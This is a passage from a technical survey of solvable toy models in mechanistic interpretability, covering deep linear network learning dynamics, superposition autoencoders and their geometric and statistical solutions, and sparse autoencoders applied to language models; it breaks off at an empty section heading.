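# Solvable toy models in interpretability and how their predictions fared in large language models

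## What it means to solve a toy model

In research on neural networks, a toy model is a very small network trained on artificial data to isolate one phenomenon of larger networks. A few toy models are simple enough to have a closed-form solution, which is a formula that gives the network's weights, its error or the course of its training without running the training. Most of the interest in them comes from mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of how a network's internal computations relate to its behaviour.

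The designers of a large language model choose how it is trained, but they don't choose what its billions of weights learn. Interpretability researchers therefore work out a mechanism on paper in a small network and then look for it in a large one. The main cases are superposition, where a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions to hold them; the arrangement of word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words; modular addition, which wraps around as on a clock face; grokking, where a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training examples; induction heads, components that continue a text by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the current word; and linear regression from examples in a prompt. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) compare such models to the harmonic oscillator and the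 hydrogen atom in physics, though researchers dispute how far the comparison holds.

### Networks, training and transformers

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of adjustable numbers, the weights, and then applies a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The outputs of each stage are the activations, which change with the input while the weights stay the same.

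Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs fall from the desired ones. For a language model, the loss on one word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Gradient descent starts from an initialization, usually small random weights, and repeats one update:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

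Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. Theorists often replace the steps with gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, because it turns the update into a differential equation. Many training runs also include weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights toward zero, so only weights that keep reducing the loss stay large.

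Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. That vector begins the token's residual stream, a running list of numbers to which each later component adds its output. Barez and colleagues write one layer, leaving out some rescaling steps, as

h′ = h + Attn(h), followed by h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

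where h is the residual stream at all positions. Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes a query vector at every position and compares it with key vectors at the positions available to it. A function called softmax turns the resulting scores into positive attention weights that sum to one. The head then averages value vectors from those positions with these weights and adds the result, after one more matrix multiplication, to the stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately: it multiplies by one matrix, applies a nonlinearity such as ReLU, and multiplies by another.

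A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. In the simplest account, the network represents each feature as one direction in its activations. For example, the property could be "this text is in French", and the length of the activation vector along that direction would measure how strongly the feature is present. In-context learning happens when a model improves at a task by using examples or other text in the prompt, with no change to its weights.

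### Four meanings of "solved"

Researchers call a toy model solved when they have written down weights that perform the task, derived the lowest loss that any weights can reach, reduced the training dynamics to a few equations, or proved that training arrives at a particular solution. Any one of these results does not necessarily imply the others.

Hand-written weights are the easiest to check. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a two-layer transformer for PARITY, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Call the number of 1s k and the number of positions n. An attention head in the first layer attends to all positions equally, and so computes the average k/n. Each position i also carries the number i/n. From these the MLP layer computes, up to the factor 1/n,

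max(0, k − i − 1) − 2 max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1)

which equals one at position i = k and zero at every other whole-number position. In the second layer one head favours odd positions and another favours even ones, and their outputs enter with opposite signs. The sign of the total then gives the parity of k. The construction made no errors on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, although its confidence sank toward that of a coin toss as the strings grew. An idealized form of layer normalization, an operation that rescales activations to a fixed variance, removed that weakness too.

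Chiang and Cholak could not get a transformer to learn this solution, or any other, to PARITY through training. They tried the same number of layers and heads and the same position encodings as in their solution, along with many other settings. They also started from their finished solution and varied the one weight that computes k/n. The loss oscillated so sharply around the correct value that gradient descent would have trouble returning to it after even a small displacement. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) attributes the failure partly to the encoding i/n, which depends on the length of the whole string and which the paper considers unusable in ordinary training. The encoding cannot be the full explanation, since Chiang and Cholak supplied it ready-made and training still failed.

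The problem also occurs outside transformers. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), a plain ReLU network had to learn the parity of an unknown subset of its d input bits. Its hidden layer had 10d units, more than enough to represent any such parity, but at around d = 30 its accuracy stayed at chance for any reasonable training time. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) shows that, in a related tree-shaped network, gradient descent cannot learn the class of parities in a number of steps polynomial in the input length, even though there are no bad local minima of the relevant kind (points where every small change of the weights raises the loss although better weights exist elsewhere). At one "halfway" point a downhill path exists, but the loss along it is flat to an order that grows with the number of bits. A hand-built solution therefore shows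 that a network of a given size can do a task, but not whether training will produce that solution.

In the second sense, solving a toy model means finding the best achievable loss. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) treats a single layer of linear attention, which is attention without the softmax, on regression problems given in the prompt. The weights with the lowest loss carry out one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. This result is exact, but many results of this type hold only in a limit. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) studied a network that compresses many rarely active features into d dimensions and then reconstructs them. They found upper and lower bounds on the best possible reduction in loss. With a cubic activation function, the two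 bounds agree, up to constant factors, only when each feature appears in at most about one input in d³, or one in a thousand for ten dimensions. When features are more common, the bounds no longer agree, and where the best loss lies between them is unknown.

A reduced training path describes how a model learns as well as what it ends up learning. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that training in their simplified transformer never leaves a 19-dimensional subspace of weight space. They then observed in experiments that three of those dimensions account for the appearance of the induction head. Calling the whole model solved would hide the fact that only the first of these results is proved.

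Of these results, a convergence proof is the strongest about training. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) proves that gradient flow on linear attention reaches a global minimum of the loss from a suitable initialization with a scale below a stated threshold. The theorem concerns the average loss over all possible prompts, not the loss on a finite sample, and it relies on the particular form of the starting weights.

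### A worked example: the two-layer linear network

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training path of a deep linear network, which has multiple layers but no nonlinearity. With two layers, such a network computes W₂W₁x. Because W₂W₁ is itself a single matrix, the network can represent the same functions as a one-layer network, provided the hidden layer is not a bottleneck, but it learns them differently. According to *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), the reason to study deep linear networks is that they separate the effect of depth on learning from its effect on what a network can express.

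The smallest case has one input, one output and two weights, a and b. The network multiplies its input by u = ab and should multiply it by a target s. For inputs with variance one, the loss is ½(s − ab)². Gradient flow moves each weight against its own slope:

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab)

By the product rule, du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). If the two weights start equal they stay equal, because their equations are then identical. In that case a² + b² = 2u and

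du/dt = 2u(s − u)

This is the logistic equation, familiar as a model of population growth. While u is close to zero, the factor u keeps growth slow. Once u is close to s, the factor s − u slows it again, and nearly all the learning happens in between. Separating the variables and integrating gives

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

where u₀ is the starting value. Setting u = s/2 gives the time at which the network has learned half of the target:

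t½ = ln(s/u₀ − 1) / (2s)

Suppose a network learns two targets at once, one of strength 4 and one of strength 1, each through its own pair of weights, with u₀ = 0.001. The stronger target reaches its halfway mark at time ln(3999)/8, or about 1.04, and the weaker one at ln(999)/2, or about 3.45. The formula gives the following course for the two targets and their combined loss.

| Time | Strength 4, share learned | Strength 1, share learned | Combined loss |
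|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.1% | 8.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 0.3% | 8.28 |
| 1.0 | 43% | 0.7% | 3.12 |
| 1.5 | 98% | 2.0% | 0.49 |
| 2.0 | over 99.9% | 5.2% | 0.45 |
| 3.45 | over 99.9% | 50% | 0.13 |
| 5.0 | over 99.9% | 96% | 0.001 |

The loss falls steeply around t = 1, hardly moves between 1.5 and 2, and then falls again. Someone watching only the loss might conclude during the plateau that training had stopped, although the learned value for the weaker target was growing exponentially throughout. In a one-layer network, the single weight obeys dw/dt = s − w, so starting from zero it reaches half of any target at t = ln 2, about 0.69. The staggered timing therefore comes from multiplying two weights.

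Realistic tasks have many inputs and outputs. The singular value decomposition splits the matrix of correlations between them into separate patterns, or modes, each with a strength called its singular value. Under the right conditions, every mode follows its own copy of the logistic equation, with its singular value as s. A network should then learn strong patterns before weak ones, in steps separated by plateaus. The review *Neural networks* (2023) describes a later application of the same mathematics to human development, which reproduced how children's knowledge of categories gradually becomes more differentiated.

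The conditions matter, because each can fail in a large network:

- The units are linear, so the network can represent only linear relations between input and output.
- The inputs are whitened, which means that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Words in ordinary text are nothing like this.
- The initial weights already line up with the modes of the task, so that no two modes compete for the same weights.
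- The two layers start in balance, with a = b.
- The learning rate is small enough for gradient flow to stand in for discrete steps, and the initial weights are small enough for plateaus to form.

The order in which the network learns the targets depends on the balance condition. The two weight equations imply that the difference c = a² − b² stays constant during gradient flow, and Simon and colleagues list the matrix version among the known conservation laws of training. When c is not zero, the equation for u becomes du/dt = √(c² + 4u²)(s − u). If |c| is much larger than 2s, the square root is nearly constant, and the network approaches every target at about the same rate, as a one-layer network does. The order of learning then disappears, even though the architecture, data and loss are unchanged. The starting value u₀ also matters. With u₀ = 0.1 instead of 0.001, the two halfway times shrink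 to about 0.46 and 1.10, and the network has already made visible progress on the weak target when its learning of the strong one speeds up.

Saxe and colleagues compared their formula with simulations, including some of nonlinear networks with tanh units. The nonlinear networks could follow similar learning curves, though Saxe and colleagues said the resemblance depended on the problem. Simon and colleagues collect later work in which nonlinear networks also learned simpler functions before more complex ones. This supports the predicted order more than the formula, because the logistic equation also gives a time for learning each pattern, and a tendency to learn simpler functions first does not confirm those times.

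### Testing a prediction on a large model

To test a prediction about weights, researchers can examine the model's weights directly. Because every component adds its output to the residual stream, they can calculate the direct effect of one component on another by multiplying the matrices that lie between them. To test a prediction about geometry, they can check whether the vectors for, say, months or numbers form the predicted shape. Barez and colleagues require a feature to be causally relevant as well as predictive, so for a full test researchers must also change the activations along the proposed direction and record the effect on the output.

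Other predictions concern a number that researchers can calculate from just the probabilities a model assigns to tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) scored in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. A strongly negative score means that the model predicts much better when it has more preceding text. The score cannot identify the mechanism, because two models could reach the same score through different internal computations.

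A third kind of test uses timing. If a theory predicts that a mechanism forms abruptly, checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) should show when it forms and what else changes then. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and Hill, 2024) starts from the observation that induction heads appear in large transformers at around the time of a notable change in the loss. The two events may have a common cause, so Singh and colleagues trained small transformers on synthetic data and held chosen activations fixed throughout training to see which parts the induction head needed to form. Few groups can afford to do that with a large model, and the evidence there is mostly that the two events happen at about the same time.

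Simon and colleagues call deep learning unusually measurable because experimenters can record every weight, activation and gradient. This is true for whoever trains the network, but everyone else depends on what the developer releases. *How far behind are open models?* distinguishes open models, whose weights anyone can download, from closed models, which outsiders can use only through an API, an interface that takes requests and returns outputs. Outsiders can measure a closed model's behaviour, including its in-context learning score if the API returns enough probabilities, but they cannot multiply its matrices or alter its activations.

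Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its index of capabilities since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and put the gap at roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with private data, which suggests that public scores somewhat overstate open models' abilities. On either estimate, researchers who test a leading open model are studying a system close to the frontier in ability, though not at it.

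Studying when a mechanism forms during training takes more than downloadable weights. Most models described as open source come without their datasets or training process, according to The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model*. Olmo 3 is an exception. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* reports that the research institute Ai2 released versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers), together with the training data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints. Outsiders can therefore follow a mechanism through the training of a capable model of that size, whereas for a closed model they have only the training measurements its developer publishes.

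## The superposition autoencoder and its solutions

Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated properties of the input, so researchers cannot read off one feature per neuron. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which the directions of features overlap. This overlap causes interference, the error that one feature adds to the readout of another when their directions are not perpendicular. The explanation is hard to check in a language model because nobody knows the model's true features in advance. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) therefore built a small network and chose its features themselves.

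### The model

Their network is an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrow layer. The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A matrix W turns it into a hidden vector Wx with only d numbers, where d is smaller than n. The same matrix, transposed, turns the hidden vector back into n numbers, and the network then adds a bias b to each and applies ReLU:

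x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W, written W_i, is the direction that represents feature i. For a single output the formula becomes

x′_i = ReLU(|W_i|² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i·W_j) x_j + b_i)

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. If all n columns had length one and were perpendicular, the interference would vanish and the copy would be perfect. But in d dimensions, at most d directions can be perpendicular to one another.

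Each feature is zero with probability 1 − p. Otherwise its value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of the other features. A small p means high sparsity. The loss is the average of Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)², where the weight I_i is the importance of feature i.

Without the ReLU, this network does no better than principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the d most useful directions in the data and discards the rest. Adapting the linear-network analysis of Saxe and colleagues, Elhage and colleagues showed that a linear network never gains by storing more than d features, because the added interference outweighs the benefit. The ReLU changes this by removing some of the interference. If an absent feature receives negative interference, the ReLU sets its output to zero, which is correct. A slightly negative bias does the same for small positive interference. Both corrections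 work well only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

### What training produced

In one experiment, the network had 20 features and five dimensions, and each feature was 30% less important than the one before. When every feature was always present, the network stored the five most important ones in perpendicular directions and ignored the others. As the features became sparser, it began to store more of them. The less important features shared dimensions first, usually in antipodal pairs, where two features point in opposite directions.

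More regular patterns appeared when all the features were equally important and equally sparse. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 such features and 30 dimensions, and measured how much of a dimension each feature received:

D_i = |W_i|⁴ / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)²

This dimensionality is one for a feature with a dimension to itself and, by convention, zero for a feature the network does not store. The values clustered at a few fractions between zero and one, each matching a regular arrangement of vectors.

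| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions used | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A network could contain many copies of these shapes, each in a subspace perpendicular to the others, so that features interfered only within their own shape. Several of the shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how mutually repelling electric charges settle on a sphere. The resemblance has a mathematical basis, since minimizing the loss amounts to spreading points over a sphere under an unusual repulsive force when exactly one feature is active and all stored directions have length one and zero bias.

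Antipodal pairs were the best arrangement over a wide range of sparsities, partly because at most 2d nonzero vectors in d dimensions can have overlaps that are all zero or negative, and d antipodal pairs reach that limit. When only one feature is active, the ReLU then removes all the interference. Storing more than 2d features requires some positive overlap. In a regular pentagon of unit vectors, for instance, neighbours overlap by cos 72°, or about 0.31, and the trained pentagons had slightly negative biases to remove this interference.

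Elhage and colleagues wrote that the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and suspected it was partly specific to their model. They were more confident that superposition itself would also occur in larger networks.

### Two features in one dimension

In the smallest case, the network has one hidden dimension for two equally important features, each present with probability p. It can store both as an antipodal pair, or store one and ignore the other.

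For the antipodal pair, take W = [1, −1] and zero bias. The hidden number is x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is present, both outputs are exactly right. If both are present, the larger one comes out too small by the value of the smaller one, and the smaller one comes out as zero. Each output is then wrong by min(x₁, x₂), so the squared errors add up to 2 min(x₁, x₂)². The average of min(x₁, x₂)² for two uniform numbers is 1/6, and both features are present with probability p². The expected loss is therefore

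L_pair = p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3

For the alternative, take W = [1, 0]. The network copies the first feature perfectly. It knows nothing about the second, and its best constant guess is the mean, p/2, which it can produce with the bias. The loss is the variance of the second feature, the mean of its square minus the square of its mean:

L_single = p/3 − p²/4

The pair has the lower loss when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, which simplifies to p < 4/7.

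| Probability p | Antipodal pair | One feature stored |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00003 | 0.0033 |
| 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.031 |
| 0.3 | 0.030 | 0.078 |
| 4/7 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 0.8 | 0.213 | 0.107 |

Sharing cuts the loss about ninefold at p = 0.1 and about a hundredfold at p = 0.01, because the pair fails only when both features appear together. The two loss curves cross at p = 4/7. As p rises through that point, the best weights jump from one arrangement to the other, and the slope of the minimum loss drops from 8/21 to 1/21. Physicists call this a first-order phase change.

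Elhage and colleagues made this comparison while varying the sparsity of both features and the importance of the second, from a tenth to ten times that of the first. They also trained ten networks at each setting. The trained networks matched the calculated map, with sharp boundaries between ignoring a feature, storing it in superposition and giving it the whole dimension.

The calculation compares a few fixed sets of weights, whereas training can adjust every length and bias. If both antipodal vectors grow to their best common length, with biases still at zero, the tie with the one-feature solution moves from p = 0.571 to about 0.582, and a small positive bias moves it further. The comparison also omits some arrangements, including one that Tom McGrath of DeepMind called "confused" in a comment published with *Toy Models of Superposition*. He calculated the exact loss for any pair of weights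 in the version without biases and found that when both features were common and important, the best weights were nearly equal, at about 1/√2 each. With these weights, the network stores the sum of the two features and outputs their average for both.

When the two features are equally important, this averaging solution has a loss of exactly p/3 − p²/4, the same as storing one feature and guessing the other. Without a bias to supply the guess, ignoring a feature gives a loss of p/3, so averaging is better. McGrath also found that some settings had two separate minima, and that training could reach the better one from a much smaller range of starting points.

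### Polygons, capacity and eigenspaces

Exact results for larger networks require further simplifications. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) assumed that exactly one feature is active in every input, the limit of extreme sparsity. They derived a formula for the loss at any weights and biases. For two hidden dimensions, they also proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero in every direction. A critical point need not be the best solution. For example, with six features in two dimensions, a pentagon that leaves one feature out has a loss of 0.0687, while a hexagon that stores all six has a loss of 0.0482.

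Both polygons matter because training can stay near one critical point before moving to another. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, the loss often plateaued and then dropped suddenly as the columns of W shifted into a new arrangement. They proved the existence of only some of the critical points, and they offer conjectures for polygons with more than eight corners.

A different simplification explains which features get space. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, replaced the ReLU with a square and asked the network to compute a weighted sum of squared features, Σ v_i x_i², with too few neurons. They called the dimensionality D_i of a feature its capacity, and in their model they could solve for the best capacity of every feature. The solution depends on a threshold λ, fixed by the total number of dimensions, and on the kurtosis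 κ. Kurtosis measures how much of a feature's variation comes from rare large values. It equals 3 for a bell curve and is much higher for sparse features. For κ above 3,

- a feature with v_i above λ gets a full dimension;
- a feature with v_i between 2λ/(κ − 1) and λ shares dimensions with others;
- a feature with v_i below 2λ/(κ − 1) gets nothing.

With κ = 21, for example, features share dimensions if their importance is between λ/10 and λ. No features share when κ is 3 or less. These results come from allocating capacity so that, among the features that share, the last bit given to each reduces the loss by the same amount.

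This model reproduces the three possible outcomes for a feature but not the small polytopes. Its best solutions always place the features that share dimensions in one large, loosely ordered group. Scherlis and colleagues concluded that the architecture affects the size of such groups, which supports the suspicion that superposition does not generally produce pentagons and tetrahedra.

In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) looked for a description that covers both the small shapes and the large groups. They trained 3,200 networks of the original ReLU design, with 1,024 features, 16 to 512 dimensions and a range of sparsities. In nearly all of them, the dimensionalities D_i added up to almost exactly the number of dimensions, d, which is the largest total possible.

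They then proved that if the dimensionalities add up to exactly d, the features fall into groups that do not interfere with one another, and each group forms a tight frame, a set of vectors that covers its subspace evenly in all directions. The proof uses the matrix F = WWᵀ. The dimensionality of feature i is at most W_iᵀF⁻¹W_i, and these upper limits always add up to d. If the dimensionalities also add up to d, each must equal its limit, which is possible only if W_i is an eigenvector of F, a vector that F only rescales, by a factor called its eigenvalue. Eigenvectors of F with different eigenvalues are perpendicular, so features can interfere only with others that share their eigenvalue.

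Every arrangement in the earlier table is a tight frame, but countless irregular arrangements are too, so the theorem limits the possible geometries without determining which one occurs. It also assumes saturation, which the trained networks approached but did not fully reach. They were furthest from it for the sparsest features, some of which spread over several eigenspaces.

### The Persian Rug solution for very large networks

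With thousands of features, there are too many arrangements to list, but averages become reliable. Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, used these averages to reduce the loss of a very large autoencoder to a function of three numbers. They let the encoder and decoder use different matrices and studied M, the product of the two. M is an n × n matrix, but its rank is at most d because everything passes through d dimensions.

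The analysis started from permutation symmetry. All features in the data are statistically alike, so swapping any two changes nothing. No trained matrix has this symmetry exactly, but the large ones had it statistically. In one network with 512 features, each present 4.5% of the time, the diagonal entries of M were all about 1.29 and the biases all about −0.18, each with a spread of around 0.01. The off-diagonal entries looked like noise around zero. As the number of features grew to 8,192, the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries became nearly the same in every row.

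If every diagonal entry equals a and every bias equals b, output i is

x′_i = ReLU(a(x_i + ν_i) + b)

where ν_i is the interference from all other features, divided by a. It is a sum of many small independent contributions. By the central limit theorem, such a sum follows a bell curve as long as no few terms dominate it, and Cowsik and colleagues checked that this condition held better and better as the networks grew. A bell curve is fully described by its mean, which the bias can absorb, and its standard deviation σ. The loss per feature is then

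L = (1 − p) E[ReLU(aν + b)²] + p E[(u − ReLU(a(u + ν) + b))²]

Here E is an average and u is the value of a present feature. The first part is the error on absent features, where interference can produce a false signal. The second is the error on present features, whose values the noise distorts. Training can set a and b freely, but it cannot make σ arbitrarily small.

The limit on σ follows from counting eigenvalues. Rescale M so that its diagonal entries are all one. Its eigenvalues then add up to n, and at most d of them are nonzero. The squares of all the entries of M add up to at least the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when d equal eigenvalues share the total. That minimum is n²/d. Subtracting the n diagonal ones and dividing by the number of rows leaves at least n/d − 1 per row for the squared off-diagonal entries. Each of those entries multiplies an input with variance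 p/3 − p²/4, so

σ² ≥ (p/3 − p²/4)(n/d − 1)

This is a version of the 1974 Welch bound, which limits how close to perpendicular n unit vectors in d dimensions can be. When n is much larger than d, their typical overlap cannot be smaller than about 1/√d. If each feature is present in 1% of inputs, σ is at least 0.17 with ten features per dimension. With a hundred, it is at least 0.57, which exceeds the average value of an active feature.

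To show that networks can reach the bound, Cowsik and colleagues constructed suitable weights by hand from a Hadamard matrix, a square array of +1s and −1s whose rows are all perpendicular. They picked d of its columns and set each entry M_ij to the average, over those columns, of the product of the entries in rows i and j. Every diagonal entry is then one, because it is an average of (±1)², and all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal, as the bound requires. A plot of the matrix resembles a Persian rug. With a and b chosen numerically, the hand-built network had essentially the same loss as trained networks across the tested range of n/d.

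The trained matrices contain no such pattern, but they do equally well. Individual weights are irrelevant in the sense that any matrix with the same a, b and σ, and with no dominant entries, has the same average loss. In the two-feature network, the overlap of −1 between the features was the entire mechanism. Here, the overlap between features 17 and 203 could have the opposite sign without changing how the network works, provided that the row statistics stayed the same. The overlap still affects individual outputs, because when feature 203 is active, it shifts the readout of feature 17 by a definite amount. But an interpretability researcher who tried to explain each of those shifts would be explaining accidents of training.

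The solution's loss also depends on how d/n compares with p. When d/n is much smaller than p, the noise overwhelms the signal, and the loss per feature stays near p/3, about the same as if the network always output zero. When d/n is much larger than p, though still small, the loss falls to the order of p²n/d, apart from logarithmic factors. No other function applied to each output separately could improve on this order, because the noise has already destroyed information about the feature's exact value. Methods from compressed sensing, which recovers sparse signals from few measurements, can recover the input exactly in this regime, but they solve an optimization problem for each input instead of applying a single layer.

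Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, whose bounds do not rely on Gaussian noise, also quantify the benefit of superposition. With their cubic activation, and features sparse enough for the upper and lower bounds to agree, superposition lowers the loss by order pd³, compared with only order pd for any arrangement without overlaps.

### Where the symmetry breaks

Cowsik and colleagues found the symmetric solution by observing trained networks and then optimizing among symmetric weights. They did not prove that asymmetric weights can never do better, and the symmetry fails in narrow networks. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the original model with 10,000 identical features, of which 50 were active in an average input. In wide networks, all the features had directions of nearly equal length. Below a critical width, the features split into two groups, one with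 directions of ordinary length and one with directions of almost zero length. The network had dropped the features in the second group, even though the data did not distinguish them from the ones it stored.

The explanation compares two costs. Dropping a feature costs roughly the average of its squared value, whatever the width. Storing it brings interference, which grows with the number of active features and shrinks as the network gets wider. If k is the average number of active features, the costs balance at a width of the order of

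d* ~ k log(n/k)

For 10,000 features with 50 active, this expression is about 265, although the theory does not determine the constant factor. Above the critical width, the loss per feature is proportional to (k²/nd) log(n/k), which agrees with the Persian Rug solution. The network showed superposition both above and below this width, storing more features than it had dimensions.

Unlike the transition in the two-feature calculation, this one is smooth, and the share of stored features rises gradually to 100% as the width grows. The result also shows that a matching loss is weak evidence of matching weights. For very narrow networks, the symmetric solution's predicted loss of about p/3 per feature is approximately correct, but the trained network reaches it by ignoring most features completely, while the symmetric solution stores all of them badly.

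### How many active features a readout can recover

Squared error penalizes a network both for identifying the wrong features and for identifying the right ones but getting their strength wrong. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) isolates the first kind of mistake. In its version of the model, each feature is either 0 or 1, and the network succeeds if its outputs are nonzero for exactly the active features.

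They first let each feature be active at random with probability p = k/n, so that k features are active on average. For directions of length one and a suitable bias, the number that enters the ReLU is

(x_i − ½) + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i·W_j)(x_j − p)

Without the sum, this would be +½ for an active feature and −½ for an inactive one. The network therefore succeeds if the sum stays between −½ and +½ for every feature. In a tight frame, the variance of the sum is at most about k/d. Keeping all n sums within these limits requires k to be well below d/log n. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that this is enough with high probability, provided that no two directions overlap too much. The limit on k depends on the number of features only through its logarithm, so if the number active at once stays fixed, a network can represent many more features with only a small increase in d.

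The guarantee is much weaker if it has to hold for every possible set of active features. Random interference partly cancels, but in the worst case all the contributions have the same sign. If the overlaps are spread evenly over all pairs and n is much larger than d, each is about 1/√d in size, and around √d of them are enough to cause an error. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found the exact limit for equiangular tight frames, in which all pairs of directions overlap by the same amount apart from sign. With 50 features in 25 dimensions, the overlap is 1/7, and the readout can handle any three active features. With four, an inactive feature's readout can rise to 4/7 and an active one's can fall to 1 − 3/7 = 4/7, so no threshold separates them in every case. They also show a set of six active features that the same frame recovers correctly, which illustrates how much less interference typical sets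 produce than the worst ones. For directions drawn at random, they could guarantee only about √(d/log n) active features.

In the theorem for random inputs, the directions are fixed and recovery stops being reliable when k reaches the order of d/log n. When a network instead adjusts its directions during training to reduce the loss, it begins to drop features at nearly the same point, which is the critical width of Guo and colleagues.

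### The assumptions behind the solutions

The different solutions rest on overlapping sets of assumptions, each of which a language model may violate.

- Features are independent. The bell-curve argument and the recovery theorem for random inputs both add up many independent contributions. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks on correlated features, the arrangements changed.
- Features are interchangeable. The Persian Rug solution needs all of them to be equally common and equally important. When Guo and colleagues made some features more common than others, the network tended to store the common ones first and gave them a larger share of the dimensions, and the critical width rose.
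- Features are sparse. In the two-feature calculation, sharing stops paying at p = 4/7. The polygon results of Chen and colleagues go to the opposite extreme and allow only one active feature at a time.
- Each feature is a single number along a single direction. Ivanov and colleagues give the days of the week as a possible exception, since a network may place them in a shared subspace in order to represent their cyclic order.
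- Reconstruction is the only task. Apart from the quadratic network of Scherlis and colleagues, the models solved here copy their features and compute nothing from them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, consider representation in superposition fairly well understood and computation in superposition not. They trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, and obtained a solution that appears to compute all 100 in superposition after they replaced the squared error with its fourth power.

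## Superposition and interference in trained language models

Toy models of superposition lead to three predictions about language models. A model should represent more features than it has dimensions. If the feature directions spread out evenly, the typical squared overlap between two of them should be inversely proportional to the number of dimensions. Because connections between features all pass through the same shared dimensions, some features should also have strong connections that serve no purpose.

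### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder works in the opposite direction to the toy autoencoder. It takes a language model's activation vector x, expands it into a much longer list z whose entries are mostly zero, and then rebuilds the original vector:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc), followed by x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function f is a nonlinearity, such as ReLU, that sets most entries to zero. Each entry of z is called a latent, and each column of W_dec is the direction that its latent adds to the copy. In the standard version, training minimizes

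|x − x̂|² + λ Σ |z_j|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes active latents with strength λ. If activations are sums of a few directions from a long list, as in the toy model, the columns of W_dec should end up close to those directions.

Sparse autoencoders were originally meant to recover features from superposition (Zhang and Wang, 2026, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*). Bricken and colleagues (2023, *Towards Monosemanticity*) applied them to a one-layer transformer and found latents for Hebrew text and for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. Templeton and colleagues (2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity*) then extracted interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model. According to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), sparse autoencoders have also been applied to GPT-4. By July 2025, Anthropic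 was training related dictionaries with tens of millions of features, and Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*) worried that Anthropic would ultimately need billions.

These numbers are far larger than the width of any layer, but they aren't counts of the model's features, because researchers choose the size of the dictionary before training. Korznikov and colleagues gave their sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, 73,728 latents because 32 latents per dimension is a standard ratio. Neurons that respond to several unrelated properties don't establish superposition either. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that such neurons also appear when feature directions are rotated away from the neurons' axes but remain perpendicular to each other. The case for superposition therefore depends on whether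 the latents match features that the model has learned.

### Comparisons with random networks

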